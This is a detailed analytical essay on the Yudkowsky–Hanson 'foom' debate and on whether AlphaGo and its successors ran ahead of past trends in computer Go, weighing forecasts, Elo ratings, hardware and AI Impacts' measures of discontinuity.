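By the time AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about foom for seven years. They debated it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, published the whole exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky thought about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them big, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and that a single team could find them and race past everyone else. Hanson thought such insights were rare and that most useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore expected AIs and the economy around them to speed up together. He also expected an AI to need much of the knowledge, or "content",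 that civilisation has built up, while Yudkowsky expected a good enough design, or "architecture", to recreate most of it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had both made their views hard to check against events. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of their predictions, describes how painful it was to find clear ones in 700 pages. The two had to work out what each position implied about the Go programs after the programs had appeared.

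### The first exchange, 2016

LessWrong readers began debating AlphaGo's significance as soon as DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016. In the thread *[Link] AlphaGo*, one commenter disputed Yudkowsky's argument that neural networks had captured a "keystone, foundational aspect" of intelligence. The commenter objected that people could have said the same about searching through possible moves when chess programs beat professionals, since chess and Go players presumably use the same brain circuits. Yet search alone kept failing at Go for nearly two decades.

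Another commenter argued the opposite, saying that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that had gone from recognising images to playing superhuman Go should soon be superhuman at everything. Someone replied that a laptop also uses the same circuits for a spreadsheet and a video game.

Yudkowsky made his case on Facebook during the match against Lee Sedol, after AlphaGo had won the second game. The Future of Life Institute republished his argument as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He claimed that events had matched his side of the 2008 debate, because one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of the rest, even though DeepMind had published how its October program worked. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not collaborated with any firm that sold Go programs. He wrote that it had reused Monte Carlo tree search,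 which everyone in the field knew, and otherwise mostly started afresh with a learning method close to that of its Atari program.

AlphaGo's rapid improvement also impressed him. In five months it had gone from beating Fan Hui to beating one of the world's best players, without any AI improving itself. He offered this as a rough picture of what might happen later with a more general method. A company would get an exciting result, put a lot of research effort and computing power into it, and have something far more powerful five months later.

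He also argued that AI spends very little time near human level, because human ability covers only a narrow band of the possible range. He wrote that AI had been roughly as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". DeepMind's ratings suggest a somewhat longer period, though still a very short one compared with a professional's career. AlphaGo gained 595 points between October and March, or about 120 a month. If it gained them evenly, it took about seven weeks to go from 100 points below a given player, where it would win 36% of their games, to 100 points above, where it would win 64%.

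Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky had laughed at the idea that professionals could spot its mistakes. He had written that if an expert preferred one move and AlphaGo played another, we should conclude that the expert had misjudged the moves. He admitted in a note at the top of the republished post that the defeat had surprised him and at least partly invalidated what he had written. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a program is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can understand and exploit, and conceded that it might be wider than he had thought.

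Yudkowsky added that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". A commenter on Hanson's blog called this nonsense and thought AlphaGo was simply somewhat better than Lee. The 4–1 score is consistent with both views. It is the average result for a lead of about 240 Elo points, but either a much stronger player or a slightly stronger one could easily get it in five games. Yudkowsky's note mostly affects his claims about how AlphaGo played, since his claims about speed and DeepMind's lead depend on other evidence.

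Hanson argued with Yudkowsky on Facebook and then replied on Overcoming Bias that individual products often improve in lumps. A small team can work in secret, find one good idea and make its product much better, although big lumps are rare and most of the value comes from many small ones. A country combines the work of a great many teams, so no single invention makes much difference to the total. Hanson defined AGI as software with near-human competence across almost the entire range of mental tasks that matter to an economy, which makes it more like a country than a product. A Go program is a product, so DeepMind's success could be as lumpy as Yudkowsky said without being unusual for software.

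An invented example shows why progress is smoother when it is averaged over many tasks. Suppose AGI means being good at 1,000 equally important tasks, and a program is equally good at all of them. If a team doubles the program's ability at one task, its average ability goes up by 0.1%. A thousand teams, each working on a different task, would raise the average in small, steady steps even though ability at each task jumped. But this works only if the tasks improve separately. If one new learning method doubles ability at 500 of the tasks at once, the average goes up by 50%, and the team that owns the method leads in half the economy.

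Yudkowsky and Hanson's underlying disagreement was about how many tasks one insight can improve. DeepMind's Atari program is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view on this than AlphaGo is, because the same method learned dozens of games without anyone adjusting it for each one. But these were all video games with a score on the screen, a much narrower range of tasks than an economy includes.

Hanson granted that small teams might produce innovations that were both general and lumpy, perhaps because AI rests more on mathematics and basic theory than other software does. He saw no sign of this yet, and asked those who did to assemble a dataset of software projects and show that AI projects stood out. A commenter asked why one ambitious team could not be the first to combine all the narrow solutions once they were widely available. Hanson replied by asking why that team would be so far ahead of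 others doing the same thing.

### The second exchange, October 2017

AlphaGo Zero gave both sides more to argue about. In the Future of Life Institute's article on the day of the announcement, Cussins (2017) wrote that the program was in an entirely new class rather than marginally better than its predecessor, and that its intelligence was "notably more general". She was comparing it with the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and left out AlphaGo Master, which had already made most of the improvement. Her claim about generality also needs qualifying. The simpler design made the method easier to apply elsewhere, but in October 2017 DeepMind had shown AlphaGo Zero playing only Go.

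In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called the result "an element of evidence" for his position over Hanson's. As he understood Hanson, the need to acquire human knowledge would hold AI back, because a program couldn't do much without it. Go players had built up such knowledge over centuries, in opening sequences, tactics and the lessons that experts give to children. AlphaGo Zero learned without any of it and played better. Yudkowsky had once said that human intelligence and our accumulated skills were "crap", and he thought that Go supported this view.

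The order of events is right, but dropping the human games explains little of the improvement, since Master, which had learned from them, had already made most of the gain. Still, the argument only requires that a program can do without human knowledge, even if that knowledge does no harm, and this is true in Go.

Yudkowsky next argued that AlphaGo Zero's design was simple and that only one laboratory had it. Hanson had expected AI companies to depend on specialised components from many other firms, but AlphaGo Zero needed only one neural network and a search algorithm. If nobody else could build it, Yudkowsky wrote, either Google had chips that others could not get, or DeepMind had unusual expertise in using existing ideas, or both. His example of an existing idea, the residual network, helps Hanson's case, because it came from Microsoft. DeepMind therefore led in Go partly thanks to an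 improvement that another company had published.

Finally, Yudkowsky pointed to how fast Go programs had improved. In two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents. Most of his case for foom had been about AI that improves itself, but here engineers had only improved and simplified a design. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". The resemblance is only in the speed, since foom means outgrowing the rest of the world and AlphaGo Zero surpassed only other Go players.

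Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI and lacks whatever makes people general. He also conceded that he had not predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress because reality turned out to be more extreme than his position.

Yudkowsky did not think that Go being a closed system was enough to defend Hanson's position, since people had needed centuries to learn the same closed game. He argued that anyone defending Hanson would now have to assume that the wider world is full of facts that even a fast AI would find very hard to learn and could not quickly absorb from people who already know them. He asked for this assumption in writing so that everyone could watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

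### Centuries of play and days of training

Writers outside the debate also contrasted centuries of human play with days of machine training. Crowder (2018), an amateur tournament player writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described how AlphaZero had learned chess "between breakfast and lunch" and then beaten Stockfish. He mentioned that AlphaZero had played 44 million practice games, and that Stockfish's supporters complained that a fixed minute per move had favoured AlphaZero. He wasn't ready to warn of an AI apocalypse, but he wrote that things were "starting to get a little weird" if an algorithm could accomplish more in a morning than humans had in a millennium and a half.

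This comparison exaggerates how abruptly AI had advanced. Crowder himself notes that chess computers had outclassed grandmasters since the 1990s, so the relevant rival was Stockfish. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against it, counting draws as half. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gjm, estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power. If each doubling of speed is worth 20 rating points, the same power would have given Stockfish about 240 more points, enough to score roughly 80% against its slower self. This suggests that hardware alone might account for AlphaZero's margin, though the estimate is very rough and Stockfish could not have run on AlphaZero's chips.

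Another commenter estimated that AlphaGo Zero learned about a million times more efficiently than humanity. The commenter assumed that 120 million serious players in history had each played two games a day for 60 years. That is about 44,000 games per player and 5 trillion in total, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero. Two people with more experience of such games objected that the number of games matters little, because human players also learn by solving problems, analysing positions and discussing games with each other.

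The answer also depends on treating humanity as a single learner. One professional becomes very strong on at most 44,000 games, less than a hundredth of what AlphaGo Zero needed. The commenter who made the calculation recognized this and wrote that we should be really worried if a new version got as good from 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero did gain experience faster than a person can. At 19 games a second, it played a professional's lifetime total in under 40 minutes.

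A program can gain experience that fast only where it can generate the experience itself. Another commenter pointed out that someone who has never been to China knows about it almost entirely from other people, and that a general AI would have to learn most facts the same way. This answers part of Yudkowsky's challenge well, but he had also asked why an AI could not absorb such knowledge quickly. Language models were later trained on a large share of human writing, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts their dependence on it in Hanson's favour and AlphaGo Zero in Yudkowsky's. It concludes that neither man predicted clearly enough to claim that events had proved him right.

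Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in the same way about why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky credited a better brain design, while Hanson credited a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, had moved towards Hanson's view after reading Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of tests resembling IQ tests, and better only at social learning. McCluskey asked why, if people have a large advantage in general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age. Human brains may simply take longer to mature. AlphaGo Zero had no culture to learn from, so a good enough learner can master at least Go without one.

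### Hanson's reply: one more simple tool

Hanson replied on LessWrong that his dispute with Yudkowsky was over whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the world economy. He doubted it could, though he had always accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. He argued that AI had often advanced quickly in narrow areas but slowly on average across all areas. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

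Hanson added that computer science already has many tools that are simple, general and superhuman. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, makes better predictions than people in many fields. None of these tools brought AGI close. Programmers solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. The design of a single tool can matter a lot, but in a large system it matters much less than all the other details. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero a new tool of the same kind and thought its makers deserved praise, but he had never claimed that all such tools had been found.

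Yudkowsky's side would be right only if complexity stopped mattering once enough good tools existed. Whoever found the last of those tools could then put together an AGI fairly easily and gain an enormous lead. Hanson disagreed but accepted that nobody could clearly prove either view wrong.

The commenters pressed him on what "simple" and "complex" meant. One argued that evolution gave people a common set of capacities for physics, chemistry and computer science, not a separate module for each, so an AI that reached human level in one science would probably reach it in the others at about the same time. Another replied that the human brain might be general in the way a toolbox is. A toolbox has no special tool for wardrobes or for chests of drawers, but its separate, narrow tools together cover most jobs. Both views are consistent with AlphaGo Zero, which learned one game with two tools,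 a network and a search.

### How far should one game move an observer?

Several commenters felt that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence. One called it weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but stronger than Hanson allowed. This commenter argued that earlier programs had captured the structure of a game through complicated combinations of parts, and that DeepMind had removed the complicated parts and got a better player. Hanson replied that he was counting it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1.

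Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the disagreement easier to see:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if Yudkowsky is right / probability of the result if Hanson is right)

Someone who gives Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would raise that to 71% if AlphaGo Zero was ten times as likely on his view as on Hanson's. The chance would rise to 33% if AlphaGo Zero was twice as likely, and to about 22% if it was only 1.1 times as likely.

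Hanson's view allows narrow software to improve abruptly, which keeps the likelihood ratio low. Yudkowsky's lost bet also lowers it, because it shows that his own view had not led him to expect such fast progress either. A surprising result supports his view only if it was even more surprising on Hanson's. But someone who thinks that accumulated knowledge is very important should have been surprised to see a program do better without it, even in a closed game. A ratio of around two therefore seems easier to defend than ten or 1.1, and it would leave most people's views roughly unchanged.

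Hanson illustrated a further objection with terrorist attacks. A very large attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each day without one is slight evidence that they are not, and over a long period the two may cancel out. In the formula, seven uneventful periods with a ratio of 0.9 each would cancel a ratio of 2 for AlphaGo Zero. This is a fair warning against counting only the days when something happens. The best response came from a commenter who saw AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth success for the same basic technique, after neural networks had transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games.

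Another commenter asked what would change people's minds. Someone who found Hanson more convincing named two things that would push them towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. They wrote that AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a trend but was weak evidence as a single data point. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence. A commenter on the other side said that foom would look less likely if researchers worked hard on neural networks that redesign themselves and saw no large gains.

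Yudkowsky was still dissatisfied in February 2018, when he discussed AlphaZero on the neuroscientist Sam Harris's podcast. In the conversation, which MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he wanted to know what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson responded the next month with a test. In most academic fields, a few papers get a great many citations and most get few, and this pattern is remarkably similar across fields after adjusting for each field's average. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, with more of it coming from a few big advances, its citations should be unusually concentrated too, but Hanson expected that they weren't. He also said that two big lumps in a row would impress him more than one.

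Hanson himself pointed out a weakness in the test. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, in which case the pattern would look the same however large the biggest advances were. A commenter raised a deeper problem, which is that research can be gradual while the ability it leads to arrives all at once. Many small improvements went into the atomic bomb, and none of them alone produced any explosion, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons.

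In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) repeated that a sudden local foom was unlikely because innovation is rarely that lumpy. Bergal (2019) interviewed him for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and reported that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. The blogger Scott Alexander later wrote, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that Paul Christiano had taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual progress. Christiano also measured how far AlphaGo had departed from the earlier trend in Go.

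## Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend in computer Go?

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about what AlphaGo's rise meant without establishing how steep it was. Establishing that requires comparing AlphaGo either with earlier forecasts or with the strength of earlier Go programs, and the two comparisons can give different results.

### What forecasters expected

DeepMind's claim that people had thought such a win "at least a decade away" rested on one recent source, the 2014 *Wired* article. In it, Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone and knew such programs better than all but a few people, predicted a win in about ten years. His forecast was about eight years too long.

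Others expected a win sooner. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Lee Sedol match began, Brundage writes that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before DeepMind's announcement. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. At a gathering around the same time, specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

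The most accurate forecast came from the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage reckons he was one year off. Yamashita was partly lucky in when he made the forecast, because progress slowed after 2011. Brundage thinks the same extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date, though not one ten years away.

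Brundage calls the claim that experts were off by a decade "arguably based on cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He is right that nobody had surveyed the experts properly. His own examples have a similar weakness, because he collected them after the win over Fan Hui, when it was easy to see which forecasts had been good. Together, the examples show that informed people disagreed widely, with forecasts ranging from Bowling's five years at most to Coulom's ten or so.

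Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that people who found Christiano's case for gradual progress convincing were the same sort whom AlphaGo had caught off guard. A commenter tested this against earlier forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users tend to agree with Christiano. The median forecast of the chance that an AI would beat a top human Go player during 2016 was around 30% before the news about Fan Hui and 90% after it. On the narrower question of whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol in March, forecasters put the chance at 64%.

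Events forecast at 30% should happen three times in ten, so AlphaGo was at most a mild surprise to these forecasters. The commenter warned against giving the forecasters much credit, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened. The figures don't support Yudkowsky's claim, but two questions are too few to refute it.

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, an AI expert in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) called superhuman Go "within reach". The expert still ranked Deep Blue's achievement higher in absolute terms, because Deep Blue had beaten the best human player.

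### Thirty years at about a stone a year

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, which are extra stones a weaker player can start with on the board. One amateur grade is worth roughly one stone. Amateur grades count down from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professional grades are much closer together.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for MIRI, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Faster hardware could account for around half of this improvement. Doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program with half the computing power. Each further doubling added less.

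Progress was uneven around this average. In the Ing challenge, which ran until 2000, the year's best program played trainee professionals in their early teens and received a handicap. The handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall at all over a different three-year period. Earlier ratings are partly guesswork. David Fotland, who wrote a leading program and supplied many of the estimates, warned that the early data were poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

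computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts public games between humans and programs, suggests some reasons for the unevenness. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped, because Go programs had no good way to use the extra power. Monte Carlo tree search then gave them one, since many processors can share the work of a search. In late 2014, programmers began to add neural networks of the type used in image recognition.

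By 2011 a program called Zen had reached amateur 5 dan. Another four stones at the old rate would have taken it to amateur 9 dan in 2015. computer-go.info treats that grade as equal to the top professional grade, so on this measure the 2011 trend implied that programs would match the world's best players in the year Yamashita predicted. Instead, progress slowed, and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone was only 6 dan. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 then brought computer Go roughly back to the 2011 trend line.

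That would make AlphaGo look almost ordinary, but the conversion into stones is doubtful. The conversion on computer-go.info assumes that a professional grade is worth a third of a stone and that a stone means the same at every level. Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, would then be only two-thirds of a stone stronger than Crazy Stone. DeepMind's ratings put him 979 Elo points above it, which is more than four stones at Silver and colleagues' rate of about 230 points per amateur dan.

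Their handicap games suggest that the larger estimate of the gap is more accurate. The single-machine AlphaGo, which they rated almost level with Fan Hui, gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones and still won 77% of the games. This result is not conclusive, because a program may beat other programs more heavily than it would beat people of the same strength, but it would be very unlikely if the gap were only two-thirds of a stone. The amateur-level programs of 2015 were probably further from professional strength than their grades suggested, which would make AlphaGo's gain larger.

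### How much was hardware?

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage accepted that it was impressive but argued that much of the jump came from more hardware. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors (CPUs) in DeepMind's tournament. The distributed AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to running neural networks. The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, more than any other Go program Brundage knew of.

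DeepMind's ratings for different versions of AlphaGo, which Brundage discusses, show how much this matters. The last column below converts each version's lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress at 200 Elo points a year, the rate Christiano later used.

| AlphaGo version, 2015 | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 48 | 1 | about 2,200 | about 270 | 1.4 |
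| Standard single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 4.8 |
| Distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 6.1 |

Brundage understates the smallest version's lead over Crazy Stone and Zen by describing it as only slightly stronger. A lead of 270 points means winning about 83% of games, and DeepMind gave this version 2 seconds a move in its hardware tests, compared with 5 seconds for Crazy Stone in the tournament. Hardware also contributed about half of the old trend. If better software alone had been adding around 100 points a year, 270 points on broadly similar hardware is nearly three years of software progress. That is a good result for one project, but far less than the six years that the distributed version suggests.

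Brundage also wanted to adjust for effort. He put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, while Grace had found that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games to train on. More people, data and machines should produce better results than the old trend, so he thought AlphaGo should be compared with what such an effort would normally achieve, though nobody had a model for estimating that.

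He overstates one point when he writes that AlphaGo beat every existing program even without tree search. In DeepMind's own ratings, the policy network playing alone was about 400 points below Crazy Stone.

Other programs were also improving quickly before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's darkfmcts3, the work of one or two people, used neural networks to gain two or three dan within a few months and reach a solid 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly also with neural networks, briefly reached the 7 dan range on the KGS server in January 2016. DeepMind's tournament did not include these newer versions, so its results overstate DeepMind's lead over the field. The newer versions don't make the break in the trend any smaller, but they suggest that part of it came from neural networks in general and would have happened without DeepMind, though perhaps more slowly.

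Brundage drew a different lesson from the hardware tests. Adding processors alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, which suggests that human players span a fairly narrow range of skill. He reasoned that if DeepMind had begun the project 10 or 20 years later, with the hardware of that time, its first version might have taken computer Go from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap. The size of a jump would then depend on how long people had left a workable idea untried, as well as on how good the idea was.

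He also extended the hardware trend to the longer thinking times of the Lee Sedol match. Even without better software, this gave AlphaGo a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He knew that DeepMind was improving the software and had hired Fan Hui to help, and he noted that Hassabis, who could see how the new version was doing, seemed confident. He therefore gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning, and it won.

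The range of human skill in Go looks narrower or wider depending on where one starts measuring. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman, from some time before 1987 until 2017. DeepMind covered the last part, from professional to the best in the world, within months. Grace's figure measures the whole period, so it doesn't rule out a jump at the end.

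### Christiano's calculation

In an online discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano estimated how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend, first measuring strength in stones. Programs had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. DeepMind estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from more hardware during play. That roughly matched the trend of one stone a year, so Christiano did not think the first wins over top humans marked a big discontinuity.

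He conceded that this understated the jump, because the AlphaGo of 2015 was a prototype and still improving fast. To see how far the new method went "after the dust settles", he used the strongest program in DeepMind's later results. He called it AlphaZero, but the figure he cited comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper and shows AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. His first estimate, which allowed for the extra computing power, put this program about six years ahead of the trend.

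He then repeated the calculation in Elo points:

years ahead = (rating gain / past gain per year) − years elapsed

He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 and past progress at about 200 points a year. At that rate, the gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of the trend.

Christiano thought this estimate was somewhat too high because at least two of the years came from better hardware during play, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. With these corrections, he estimated seven to nine years. He later said that his best guess, all things considered, was probably 10, and admitted that this was "just a lot bigger than 5", the lower figure he had given earlier.

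The starting point also needs correcting. DeepMind (2017) published a chart that puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points, about 3,200 or 3,300 below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. Christiano spread this gain over five years, but DeepMind had tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so the gain seems to have taken about two and a half. At 200 points a year, this would put AlphaGo Zero nearly 14 years ahead of the trend. Subtracting the same two to four years for hardware and inflated ratings leaves 10 to 12, close to Christiano's final guess.

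The rate of past progress matters even more, and nobody knows it precisely.

| Past progress per year | Years ahead, from 2012 as Christiano assumed | Years ahead, from Crazy Stone in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Elo points | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| 200 | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| 230 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

The row for 230 points combines Grace's rate of one stone a year with DeepMind's conversion. A lower rate would fit the slow years before 2015, and a higher one the months when several programs were adding neural networks. The table's figures don't include Christiano's corrections for hardware and self-play. The result is positive in every row, so AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the trend on any of these assumptions, but it is much less certain whether it was ahead by six years or nineteen.

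### Was it a discontinuity?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a moderate discontinuity as 10 to 100 years of past progress occurring at once, and a large one as more than 100 years. Christiano's best guess of 10 years is at the bottom of the moderate range.

AI Impacts does not appear to have applied the standard to Go. None of its 21 completed case studies is about Go. Grace's 2020 page for the project measures how long programs took to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her earlier findings and leaves out developments since 2013.

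The method compares each new record with the one before, rather than the first program with the last. The table applies it to DeepMind's ratings, using a trend of 200 points a year, and assumes Crazy Stone is six months older than the first AlphaGo.

| New record | Gain over previous record | Worth, in years | Time taken | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 1,215 | 6.1 | about 6 months | 5.6 |
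| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 595 | 3.0 | 5 months | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 10 months | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 327 | 1.6 | 9 months | 0.9 |

No single program jumped ten years ahead of the trend, although together the jumps add up to nearly 14 years. If the trend is taken to be 150 points a year, the first AlphaGo was about 7.6 years ahead, still below the ten-year threshold. But if DeepMind had worked in secret until October 2017 and then revealed only AlphaGo Zero, the same progress would have counted as one moderate discontinuity. How often a lab publishes shouldn't affect how abruptly AI advances, but it does affect the size of the jumps outsiders see, and those jumps matter to anyone worried about being caught unprepared.

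AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. The sample is not random, because the researchers looked for likely jumps, and they treat their figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. AlphaGo Zero's jump of about ten years is small compared with that of nuclear weapons, which brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

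Two of the cases AI Impacts studied were from AI. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found no such jump with AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, though it had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

### The dispute over measures

Yudkowsky argued that Elo was the obvious measure of progress, and he suspected that Christiano had converted it into handicap stones because they made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. He asked what progress in chess would look like if measured in pawns. Based on his own sense of the game, he considered going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years an enormous leap. He also wondered whether the programs had earned their amateur grades only under narrow conditions, such as particular time limits.

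Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to the gap between neighbouring grades among strong amateurs. He was not claiming that AlphaGo Zero could give its predecessor eight handicap stones, the claim that had astonished Yudkowsky. He also pointed out that the graph of past progress dated from 2014, well before AlphaGo. It is slightly older, since Grace's report is from December 2013.

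This is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, at least for the trend itself, because Grace could not have drawn her graph to make AlphaGo look smaller. But others chose which later program to compare with the trend and how to convert stones into points, and the estimate of AlphaGo's lead depends heavily on both choices. Christiano's estimate moved from about six years to 11 within one conversation. Roughly half of the difference arose because he had subtracted the effect of extra computing power from the six but not yet from the 11. The rest came from using 200 points a year, rather than the 230 implied by a stone a year, and from counting a somewhat larger total gain. His revisions went against his own side of the argument, so it is unlikely that he deliberately picked figures to support it.

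AI Impacts' study contains examples of the same difficulty. If the researchers assume linear or exponential growth, the size of Royal Navy warships shows eleven jumps by one measure and six by another. If they fit a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster, all of these jumps disappear. Land speed records show no jumps against one straight line but four against a series of shorter lines.

Yudkowsky also complained more broadly that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. Christiano answered that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and he challenged Yudkowsky to name a technology other than nuclear weapons that had jumped the way Yudkowsky expected AI to. AI Impacts' figures partly support each of them. Its researchers found jumps in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the height of a building, but in only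 2 of the 6 that came close to measuring how well a product did its job. The samples are small, but the results fit Christiano's view that innovations can jump while whole industries seldom do. Elo ratings measure how well a Go program does its job, so a jump of ten years would be less typical there than in, say, the height of towers.

Christiano was also frustrated that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as something that should have surprised him. He said it had not particularly surprised him, and he asked Yudkowsky to predict or bet on similar future events. This request was reasonable because Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either, and neither man can earn much credit for explaining it afterwards.

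### Still in dispute in 2025

The same disagreement returned in 2025 in the comments under "The Problem", MIRI's essay arguing that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. One commenter suggested that Go programs had gone "instantly" from useless as training opponents to far better than any human. Another objected that Zen was already stronger than most hobbyists in 2011, and thought that by 2014 programs were useful even to players preparing for professional certification. The second commenter added that Lee Sedol could probably have beaten the AlphaGo of October 2015, and that he still won a game against AlphaGo in March 2016.

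Someone then quoted Scott Alexander's summary of the history in his *Superintelligence FAQ*. In 1997, the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Alexander concludes that programs went from "dumber than children" to smarter than any human in eighteen years, and from never having beaten a professional to overwhelming world champion in six months. The objector agreed that this was accurate but said it makes progress look more abrupt than it was, because it leaves out the years from 2011 to 2015, when programs played at about the level of the strongest amateurs.

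Alexander's starting point is also misleading, because the child was a trainee professional. computer-go.info records that three Taiwanese trainees each played Handtalk with that handicap in late 1997, and that two of them lost. It rates the trainees at amateur 6 dan, which makes Handtalk about 6 kyu, well above a beginner. Going from 6 kyu to 9 dan is a gain of 14 stones in a little over 18 years, or about 0.8 a year, slightly below Grace's average. The weakness is again the conversion at the professional end, where a stone seems to be worth many more Elo points than in the site's conversion.

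Another commenter argued that if strong Go programs had been worth a lot of money, someone would have built them earlier and progress from amateur to superhuman play would have taken longer. Christiano had similarly attributed DeepMind's rapid progress in 2021 to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

Chess allows a rough test of this explanation, because DeepMind used nearly the same method there against programs that specialists had refined for decades. In the 1,000-game match, AlphaZero scored 57.5% against Stockfish, counting draws as half, which is a lead of about 52 Elo points. Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades, so its lead equaled about one year of past progress in chess, compared with roughly ten years for AlphaGo Zero in Go. Draws are so common between strong chess programs that the ratings may understate AlphaZero's advantage,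 and Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind was aiming for a simpler and more general program, not the strongest one. Even if AlphaZero's lead were several times larger, the jump in chess would still be much smaller than the one in Go.

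## How much computing did the results need, and how soon did others match them?

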